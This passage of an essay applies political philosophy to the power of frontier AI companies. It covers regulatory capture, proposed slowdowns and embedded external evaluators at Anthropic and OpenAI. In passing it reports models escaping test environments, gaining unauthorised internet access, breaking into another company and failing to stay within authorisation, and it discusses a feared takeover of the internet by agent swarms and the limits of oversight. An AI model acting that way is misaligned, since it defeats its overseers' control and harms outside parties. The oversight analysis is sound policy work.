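They can check whether the power fits the danger, as Least Discretion requires. If the harbour master also bans sailors from sleeping on board, they will reasonably suspect that she wants customers for her inn. But people also claim too much power out of caution or carelessness, and a clever liar will claim only the powers that fit her story.

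Outsiders can also watch whether the holders make sacrifices when their stated reason demands it. Suppose an outsider thinks a company's leaders are equally likely to be sincere or pretending, and that sincere leaders would delay a risky model 80% of the time. If a delay requires little sacrifice, perhaps 60% of pretenders would also delay, so seeing one should raise her confidence that the leaders are sincere only from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or about 57%. If the sacrifice is so large that only 10% of pretenders would accept it, her confidence should rise to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%. But outsiders seldom know how much a company gives up by delaying. A fanatic will also sacrifice a lot for a bad cause, and a patient pretender may give up money now to get more power later.

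If a less unequal arrangement would work as well, sincere holders of control should accept it. For example, the harbour master could send the forecasts to a committee of captains and let them decide. If she refuses, she may honestly think the captains would take too many risks, so her refusal proves little while people disagree about whether the committee would work. Her refusal is stronger evidence of a pretext if she has already said that it would.

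The fourth test is whether holders give up the power when the reason for it no longer applies. This is the most direct of the five tests, because the holders still profit from the power after the danger has gone. But it comes too late to help anyone decide whether to trust them in the first place. It also requires people to agree that the danger has passed, which is much easier if the holders have said in advance what would count as evidence of that.

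Finally, a reason is more likely to be a pretext if the holders don't apply it to themselves. If a harbour master tells everyone else to stay in port but sends out her own ship, she probably doesn't expect a storm. There can be a good explanation for the exception, such as that her ship is a lifeboat and has to go out in bad weather. A hypocrite can also be right about the danger, like a doctor who smokes and tells her patients to stop.

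Companies that know about these tests can easily pass some of them. A press office can make sure that a company's claims fit the danger it cites and that its chief executive praises independent oversight. The most informative evidence is conduct that would be hard to fake. A bad result is evidence about those who hold control, but the danger they describe may still be real.

### Are safety rules regulatory capture?

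Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets the government to regulate in its favour rather than the public's. On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, described his fear of AI.

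Amodei replied a week later. Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California law that makes frontier model developers publish their safety policies, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei pointed out that this threshold protects start-ups, and that Anthropic had no reason to harm them because tens of thousands were its customers.

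The exemption is a good answer to Sacks's main complaint. Complying with a regulation often costs large and small companies about the same amount. A $20 million audit would take 20% of a company's revenue if it earns $100 million a year, but only 0.04% if it earns $50 billion. Anthropic would therefore have gained most from a law with no exemption, but it supported a law that had one.

SB 53 is still weak evidence of sincerity, because it required little change from Anthropic. The company already published a safety policy, so the law mostly required its large competitors to do the same. Even that requirement may be easy to satisfy. The blogger thezvi complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps another as its real policy.

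In April 2026, OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded frontier developers from liability for some very large disasters, provided they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed it. Safety is a weak reason for such a shield, since a company that expects to pay for a disaster has more reason to prevent one. The bill also attached a private benefit to a public duty that sounds responsible, the combination Yandle would look for.

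*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a federal law much more demanding than SB 53. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the law would cover only frontier companies, and that regulators could stop them from releasing a model, training it or even using it internally. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A company trying to capture its regulator would usually ask for the opposite on both points.

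These proposals would hurt Anthropic if Congress adopted them, but proposing them does not, and President Trump had already rejected a slowdown. In February 2026, Anthropic also gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. The donation is hard to interpret, because a company would spend money on politics whether it wanted to protect the public or itself.

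Trump has asked when industry leaders ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. The article cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. But companies can also want a rule that burdens all of them. Two AI developers would want such a rule if each were racing only because it expected the other to race.

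The charge of capture is more convincing for rules about open weights. If a law required developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, no developer, however small, could publish the weights of such a model. Companies that keep their weights secret would lose some of their cheapest competitors. The reasons for keeping dangerous models in few hands might still justify the law, but the companies that gain from it should not decide which models count as dangerous.

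Sacks's accusation also needs testing. He is a venture capitalist, and investors in start-ups benefit from light regulation just as large companies may benefit from heavy regulation. These interests don't prove either Sacks or Amodei wrong. On the evidence so far, though, Anthropic's reason for supporting state laws looks more like a sound one that also suits the company than like a pretext.

### The call to slow down

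In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went beyond transparency rules and argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, such a swarm could take over the whole internet by turning other people's machines into a network it controlled.

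He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Current models are good subjects for research, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan starts with outside evaluators inside each company, followed by coordination among companies in democracies and then with authoritarian governments.

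The second step has drawn most of the suspicion. Companies that agree to slow down may be breaking competition law, so the plan calls for an exemption. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* grants that Amodei may have some benevolent intentions, but argues that the plan would create a cartel protecting Anthropic from new competitors. Critics in China make a similar complaint on behalf of their country. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state-run *Global Times*, which called the proposal an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

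Karpf (2026) objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. A company in the lead has an obvious reason to propose that everyone slow down. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". If he is right, he can support one without giving up those advantages, so his support is weak evidence of sincerity. But such a slowdown would also be a better plan than one that ruined the companies taking part.

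The danger he describes would justify an agreement about how fast companies train more capable models and what safeguards they use, but not one about prices, customers or salaries. An exemption would be much harder to use as cover for a cartel if it covered only the first kind of agreement, allowed inspections by regulators, and expired unless they renewed it. If the companies asked for a broader exemption, that would count heavily against them.

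The effect of the speed limit that Amodei proposed in November also depends on how lawmakers would write it. Once a company had trained a significantly more powerful model, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. If "more powerful" means more powerful than any other company's model, the limit applies only to the leader, and its rivals can catch up. If it means more powerful than the same company's previous model, every company has to wait and the leader stays ahead. Both versions slow the process Amodei fears, but a leader that wanted to protect its position would choose the second.

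Another objection comes from people who fear AI more than Amodei does. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. A former employee, Jacob Coxon, spoke there. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. These critics accept that the danger is real, but think the company's leaders fail to apply their own warnings to themselves.

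Amodei argues that a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes it can be built safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. As thezvi objects, he does not explain how the company would find out that it was wrong. Anthropic could therefore keep believing that powerful AI can be built safely because the belief is convenient.

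### What the pauses cost

Both leading companies have slowed some of their own work. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and moved resources to safety after a model escaped its test environment (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). It paused again in September, after another model gained limited access to the internet on the 20th. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, so the second pause lasted at most eleven days. During that pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it says it fixed the new flaws they found.

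OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

This probably cost OpenAI more than either pause, because it had a finished product to sell. But OpenAI also had selfish reasons to hold the model back. Its agents had already broken into another company, and customers might have sued or left if a new model had done the same to them. A car manufacturer that finds faulty brakes will usually delay the car, whether its directors care about drivers or only about lawsuits. The decision shows that OpenAI can give up revenue when a danger is plain and the blame would fall on the company. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if the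 harm fell on strangers who could never trace it back to the company.

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no particular incident had caused the delay, and that the company wanted to hold itself to "a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company is using the time to better protect its weights and improve the model's alignment. It has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. A company using safety as a pretext would be unlikely to move so many of the people who build its products.

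Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher after the announcement, which came eleven days after the company went public and raised a record $81 billion. This rise is weaker evidence against the company than it looks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that funds tracking a major share index had to buy the stock that day. It adds that attentive investors already knew about a delay of more than a month, because Anthropic had listed it among the risks to its business in the prospectus it filed on 26 October.

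The same post objects, more convincingly, that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay. Outsiders did not see the original date and will not see when training starts. The New Indian Express raises this problem for any agreement to slow down. Satellites could count the missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit, but a data centre that is training a new model looks the same from outside as one that is answering users' questions. The post still argues that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus could have legal consequences.

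Anthropic is also trying out its own speed limit. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it to make future models more capable. If the new model would make research 1.35 times as fast, the company loses roughly 14 × 0.35, or about five days of progress. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, it would lose 21 to 32 days. These figures are probably too high, since researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait. The trial therefore delays Anthropic only a little, and the company is asking Congress to impose a limit at least four times as long.

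That difference need not be hypocritical, since someone who sincerely wanted a slowdown might still do less alone than she would accept under a rule that applied to everyone. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's second essay, makes the same argument. It says the September pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, and it asks for shared standards so that cautious companies do not fall behind.

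Anthropic may have sacrificed the most through an earlier act of restraint, when it withheld Mythos from February to June. Amodei wrote in October that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Competitors did catch up quickly, which supports him. But Anthropic was selling the model to selected partners for part of that time and could use it for its own research.

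Neither company has slowed down much where it would hurt sales most. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. Karpf (2026) remarks in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale either. Amodei could reply that he had called for slower AI progress, not for a halt to other business such as selling shares. But the sale raised $81 billion, some of which Anthropic will presumably spend on computing power, and brought in new shareholders who expect the company to grow.

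Anthropic has said it may extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. If a competitor releases a better model before then, an extension would be a much bigger sacrifice for Anthropic than the first six weeks were, and outsiders could learn more from its decision.

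## Whether a sound reason is enough if the holders judge it themselves

Suppose a harbour master passes every test of honesty. The storm is real, she would close the harbour even if she owned no inn, and she reopens it as soon as the wind drops. But only she sees the forecasts, so the sailors have no way of knowing that she makes them safer.

Outsiders often depend on AI companies in the same way. Philosophers disagree about whether a good reason for having power is enough to justify that power when only the powerful can check the reason.

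### Reasons that work in secret

Impersonal Justification doesn't require anyone but the holders of power to know the reason for it. The harbour master's office meets Kolodny's two conditions if it protects sailors' lives better than any less unequal arrangement would and she uses no more discretion than that requires, whether or not she shows anyone the forecasts.

But those are only two of several conditions. Pettit notes that Kolodny's list also includes accountability, which requires officials to answer to the people under their power without those people answering to them in the same way. The harbour master answers to nobody, and the sailors have no influence over her decisions. Kolodny's book leaves open whether the other factors could suffice without equal influence. Sharp calls this a striking departure from Kolodny's earlier work, which gave democracy a more essential role. So the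 book does not establish either that a good reason is enough to justify a holder's control of frontier AI or that only democracy could justify it.

Kolodny explains how influence at one level can make up for inequality at another. If a committee controls how the harbour master uses her power, the sailors are ultimately subject to the committee. If the sailors also have an equal say in the committee, they are less subordinate to her, even though they still have to obey her during a storm. This works only if the committee actually controls her. A committee that just read the forecasts and published reports would inform the sailors without giving them any more power.

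Kolodny accepts in *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?* that people may worry about what they can predict others will do, so information still matters on his view. Sailors who never see a forecast can predict very little. Kolodny could say this gives them a claim to be told more, which is a claim to improvement, without making them anyone's inferiors.

That reply may separate the two complaints too sharply. As Pettit reads him, Kolodny thinks greater power can become subordination through how the weaker party responds to it, for instance by worrying about how the stronger party might use it. If the harbour master keeps her evidence secret, the sailors have grounds to worry, and her secrecy then helps to create the subordination that her good reason was supposed to prevent.

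### Power that nobody else can check

For Pettit, the sailors have a complaint even on calm nights. One agent dominates another if it can interfere, more or less at will, in the other's basic liberties, meaning the choices that matter most for living well in a particular society. His example is an employer who could fire people for their political opinions but never does. The employees can say what they like only because the employer lets them.

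For Pettit, interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it or misrepresenting it. Some of AI companies' powers fit this description better than others. A holder who could train a model to mislead users about their medical or political choices would have the power to interfere. Declining to release a new model is harder to classify, because outsiders never had the option of using it. Kolodny's account covers that case more easily, since it includes the power to withhold goods. Pettit's complaint therefore applies to fewer of a holder's powers, but where it does apply, the holder cannot answer it just by behaving well.

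Kolodny replies that domination of this kind is unavoidable. If being able to interfere with people is enough to dominate them, and both groups and individuals can dominate, then a state that protects people from their bosses will itself dominate them. Giving the public a check on the state doesn't help, because everybody else could then join forces against any one person, and nobody would be left to stop them. Since the complaint applies to every possible society, it gives us no reason to choose one over another.

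Pettit answers that a group might form and attack someone even though no existing group is able to do so. A crowd of strangers has no power over a passer-by if none of them knows that the others would join in. He also points out that people can act together on a few fixed plans without being able to act together however they like. Drivers jointly prevent collisions by following the rules of the road, but those rules give them no way to organise an attack on cyclists. Similarly, citizens who vote and bring lawsuits can restrain a government without being able to persecute one of their neighbours.

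This defeats the claim that everybody dominates everybody. It works less well when applied to an organised majority, which may well have a plan for using the state against a minority, so Pettit also needs independent courts and other constitutional limits. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, he and Frank Lovett accept that probability also matters, and that societies should make secure freedom from interference as probable as they can.

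Pettit's reply is useful for designing checks on AI. An inspector who can stop a training run, but cannot use the model or choose its customers, restrains the holders without acquiring their powers, whereas a ministry that took over the company would acquire all of them. So republicans can ask for a check on the holders without creating a second group as powerful as the first.

Pettit also objects that Kolodny never makes clear whether officials must be forced to meet the tempering conditions or may choose to. If choosing is enough, powerful people can stop subordinating others just by being good. Pettit's example is Torvald and Nora, the married couple in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. The law and customs of the time give Torvald power over Nora, and Pettit thinks that on Kolodny's view, Torvald's goodwill would be enough to end her subordination.

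Kolodny has a better answer to this example than Pettit allows. Marriage works at least as well when husbands have no such power, so Torvald's position has no impersonal justification, however kind he is. Likewise, if an AI company would be just as safe with an inspector who could overrule its leaders, it fails Kolodny's test if it has no inspector. He and Pettit disagree in practice only when a check would make people less safe, for example by leaking secrets or delaying an urgent repair. In that case, Kolodny can accept unchecked power, while Pettit has to say that it dominates people even if it is worth having.

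### Good results and the right to rule

The philosopher Richard Arneson's position favors the holders more than Kolodny's does. In *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004), he argues that nobody has a basic right to a share of political power, not even a vote. On his view, power over other people must be justified by its results for everyone. If rule by a few produced the best results in the long run, the rest would have no further complaint. Arneson thinks democracy usually produces better results, so he is not recommending dictatorship.

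This view is appealing because a sailor whose life the harbour master has saved may not care that he had no say in her decision. Secrecy would matter to Arneson only if it led to worse results. It often does, because people who answer to nobody are slow to find and correct their mistakes. A holder who justifies their control by its results therefore has to count the mistakes that outsiders could have caught.

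David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), accepts that some people know better than others what ought to be done, but denies that this entitles them to rule. He replies to anyone who thinks it does, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A dietitian who knows what her neighbour should eat still has no right to lock his fridge. Estlund argues that a justification for ruling people has to be acceptable from every reasonable point of view among them, and that reasonable people will always dispute a claim that a particular group is wise enough to rule the others.

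Arneson can object that this is too demanding when lives are at stake. If the harbour master is right about the storm, letting ships sail because some reasonable captain doubts her judgement will drown people.

Estlund himself describes an emergency in which someone gains authority over another person without his consent. After a plane crash, a flight attendant orders a passenger to help with the injured. The passenger must do as she says even if he never agreed to, because it would be wrong of him to refuse. The leaders of an AI company might claim the same kind of authority to prevent a catastrophe. But the passenger can see the emergency for himself and needs to obey for only a few minutes, while the company's leaders ask for years of deference based on evidence they mostly keep to themselves. Their claim would be stronger if they showed people that evidence.

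Kolodny takes a position between Arneson and Estlund. He writes in his 2025 replies that elected representatives who defy the voters may be making the correct decision, and even the one they should make on balance, but not a democratic one. A holder of AI can likewise be right to withhold a model and still owe people an explanation of why the decision was hers to make.

### Experts on means and on ends

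The political scientist Robert Dahl thought that nuclear weapons had already put a few experts in charge of everyone's survival. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), he compares them to the guardians in Plato's *Republic*, who rule because they know best. Dahl argues that real guardians would need technical knowledge, moral understanding and the will to act on both, and that nuclear experts have only the first to an unusual degree. A physicist can calculate what a warhead would do to a city, but she can't use physics to decide how many of its own cities her country should risk to protect an ally.

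Decisions about AI also mix factual questions with moral ones. Suppose that releasing a model would speed up medical research enough to save 3,000 lives, but would also create a 2% chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people. The release would save more lives on average, since the attack's expected toll is 2,000. But most of the people who would die in the attack are not the patients who would benefit. The engineers may be the best judges of how likely an attack is, but they have no special knowledge of whether it is fair to expose one group to that risk for the sake of another.

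Someone could reply that ordinary voters have no special knowledge of this either, and that they understand the 2% less well. Voters may also be unable to separate the two questions, because every estimate involves judgement about which mistakes would be worse. But Dahl's argument requires only that the experts not be so much wiser about ends that everyone else should leave the matter to them.

In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Dahl also proposed a way to make citizens better informed. About a thousand of them, chosen by lot, would study a single issue for perhaps a year with help from experts, then announce what they thought the government should do. Sharp, too, thinks Kolodny is too quick to reject the idea that such assemblies could reduce hierarchy. An assembly would be too slow to decide on each release of an AI model, but it could set in advance how much risk to strangers a release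 may create and leave engineers to work out whether a particular model stays below that level. Its members would need to see some confidential evidence but would not need a copy of the model.

### Agreement that the power has produced

A holder cannot always justify her control by pointing to the public's acceptance of her reasons. According to the "critical theory principle" in the philosopher Bernard Williams's *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), people's acceptance of a justification does not count if the coercive power being justified produced that acceptance. If priests run all the schools and teach every child that the gods chose the priests to rule, the children's sincere agreement as adults does not support the priests' position.

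Every belief has some cause, and most people learn about politics from somebody with power, so Williams needed a way to tell harmful influence from harmless influence. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), he suggested asking whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it. The priests' subjects probably would, but a child who learned at a state school that smoking causes cancer would not, because the evidence doesn't depend on who runs the school.

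Williams was writing about coercive power, and AI companies seldom coerce people, so applying his principle to them extends it. But his reason for distrusting the priests' subjects applies to anyone who can shape what others believe about her power. AI companies can do this because they publish much of what the public knows about the dangers of unreleased models, and they train the systems that many people now ask to explain those dangers.

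Most people who believe that Claude Mythos Preview was dangerous first heard it from Anthropic or from reports of its statements. Their belief still passes Williams's test fairly well, because AISI also tested the model and published its findings. A user's trust in Anthropic's leaders does less well if it came from talking to Claude about them, because Anthropic wrote the constitution it uses to train Claude, including the passage that describes the company as a calculated bet. A user who learned this might keep her opinion, but she would have good reason to look for another source.

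Even a chatbot's honest opinion of its maker can be nearly worthless as evidence. Suppose a chatbot would call its maker's safeguards adequate 95% of the time if they were adequate and 90% of the time if they were not. If it calls them adequate, a user who was 50% confident that they were should raise her confidence only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. Now suppose an independent evaluator would call them adequate 90% of the time if they were and 20% of the time if they were not. The same verdict from that evaluator should raise her confidence from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%.

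The principle doesn't show that a belief is false, and it applies to reassurance as well as to warnings. A company that trained its model to play down the dangers could not cite public calm as support for releasing whatever it liked.

Williams's principle is also a problem for people who define legitimacy by public opinion. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that AI systems can work well and still lack legitimacy, meaning that the people subject to them do not regard their power as rightful. Companies have tried to gain legitimacy through constitutions, appeals and court-like bodies such as Meta's Oversight Board. Abiri thinks these can make a company's decisions less arbitrary but cannot justify how much power its chief executive has.

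That seems right, but on his definition, a company could become legitimate by persuading everyone that it was. His remedies offer some protection against this. He wants public institutions to help make the rules, companies to give reasons that ordinary people can follow, and an impartial body to hear challenges. People who can challenge a decision and see the evidence depend less on the company's account of itself.

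### What METR can see at Anthropic

In September 2026, Amodei and Altman each promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, explains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) why outsiders could learn more this way than from earlier tests. Evaluators had often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. But a model can do harm while its developer is still using it internally, and the danger also depends on how well the developer monitors it. Apollo argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier.

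Companies had already given some access of this kind. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR studied several companies' most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. But the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

Anthropic's new arrangement is more generous. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced on 15 October that METR had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, gives the terms. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings,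 but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly disagree with a redaction, provided it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

Anthropic chose METR as an evaluator, and it gives other evaluators less freedom. It sorts evaluators into three tiers, and those in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval before they publish anything. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

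METR published its first results under the arrangement on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff did the equivalent of two and a half full-time jobs at Anthropic between August and October. They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

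According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR also found a difference between Anthropic's public and private reports. The public report, in August, said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

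A reader of Anthropic's public statement could have concluded that the company was confident it was below a worrying threshold, when its staff were not sure. The statement was not false, and the gap between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but no outsider could have discovered the staff's uncertainty from the published report alone. An evaluator with inside access corrected the company's account of a danger that its chief executive cites to justify his proposals.

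The public still cannot check METR's work. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Outsiders now have to trust an organisation that Anthropic doesn't pay, rather than Anthropic itself, which is an improvement. The rights that Anthropic announced let METR inspect and publish, and so embarrass the company's leaders, but in Kolodny's terms they do not create a higher authority that could control how those leaders use their power.

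### What four assessors can see at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November that Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would study its models from the inside. OpenAI chose all four. Apollo will look for signs that models work against their developers' intentions. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will review the company's own tests for deception and similar faults. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some of its findings.

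Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will work at OpenAI for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the staff can use relevant code, training data and unfinished versions of models, but only to investigate agreed claims about particular models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information to protect its security or trade secrets, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

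OpenAI also selects the employees whom Apollo may question, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read the company's internal messages either. She compares this to being an employee who may discuss company business only with approved colleagues. Her comments appear in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a story by the American broadcaster NPR.

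These limits matter more in combination. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that managers ignored her warning about a model, the obvious way to establish this independently would be to read her messages to them, which Apollo cannot do. If OpenAI then refused to confirm her account, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions, but could not publish what she said.

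There are some good reasons for these rules. Employees sometimes repeat rumours, and a company can reasonably want to correct a mistake before it is published. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. But a company could correct mistakes by publishing a reply next to the evaluators' report, without deciding which conversations the evaluators may use.

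Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls well short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. Judging by the published terms, he is correct. Apollo's right to explain what it could not see is still valuable, because it lets readers judge how far to trust a favourable report.

These assessments will take time to produce evidence. If the pilots began when the organisations announced them, Transluce's six-week pilot would end in late December and Apollo's four-month pilot in March 2027.

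### Checks that the companies do not control

A promise to admit evaluators depends on the company's willingness to keep it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed in September, was supposed to make such promises more general. It calls for an external auditor as well as internal controls. President Trump described it as "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

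The companies have met the accord's demand for outside scrutiny by using evaluators they chose themselves. Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's access, and OpenAI said its four assessments supported its commitments under the accord, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. So the accord has not yet given outsiders a separate source of evidence about either company. The terms each company has negotiated still determine what outsiders can see and what the evaluators may publish.

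Illinois has passed a law that requires audits of frontier developers, which California's SB 53 does not. A legal requirement is firmer than a pledge, because a company cannot drop it when its rivals get ahead. But a compulsory audit may still not be independent. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other work for Enron. It approved accounts that hid enormous debts. If AI auditors depend on the developers they audit for their next contract, they will be under similar pressure. The law will help outsiders check the companies' claims only once auditors have reported under it and people can read enough of the reports to see what the auditors examined.

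In a lawsuit, a court can also order a company to hand over evidence, including internal messages that Apollo is not allowed to read. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general claims that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro. OpenAI has yet to answer the accusation in court.

The European Union has the strongest powers on paper. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's (2024) rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and, if they are not enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must provide access, which may include source code. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is more, and can order a company to restrict a model or withdraw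 it from the European market.

The Commission can therefore change what a company does, unlike an evaluator that can only issue a critical report. Its power comes from institutions that European voters influence, at least indirectly, so for Europeans it could partly serve the same purpose as the sailors' committee. People elsewhere may benefit from what it finds, but they have no say in how it uses these powers.

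The Act does less to let the public see the evidence. It protects trade secrets and does not require the AI Office to publish its evaluations, so the office could have evaluated a model without the public knowing. The Act also applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market, so the office may find it harder to examine a model that a developer uses only for its own research. Outsiders know least about these models.
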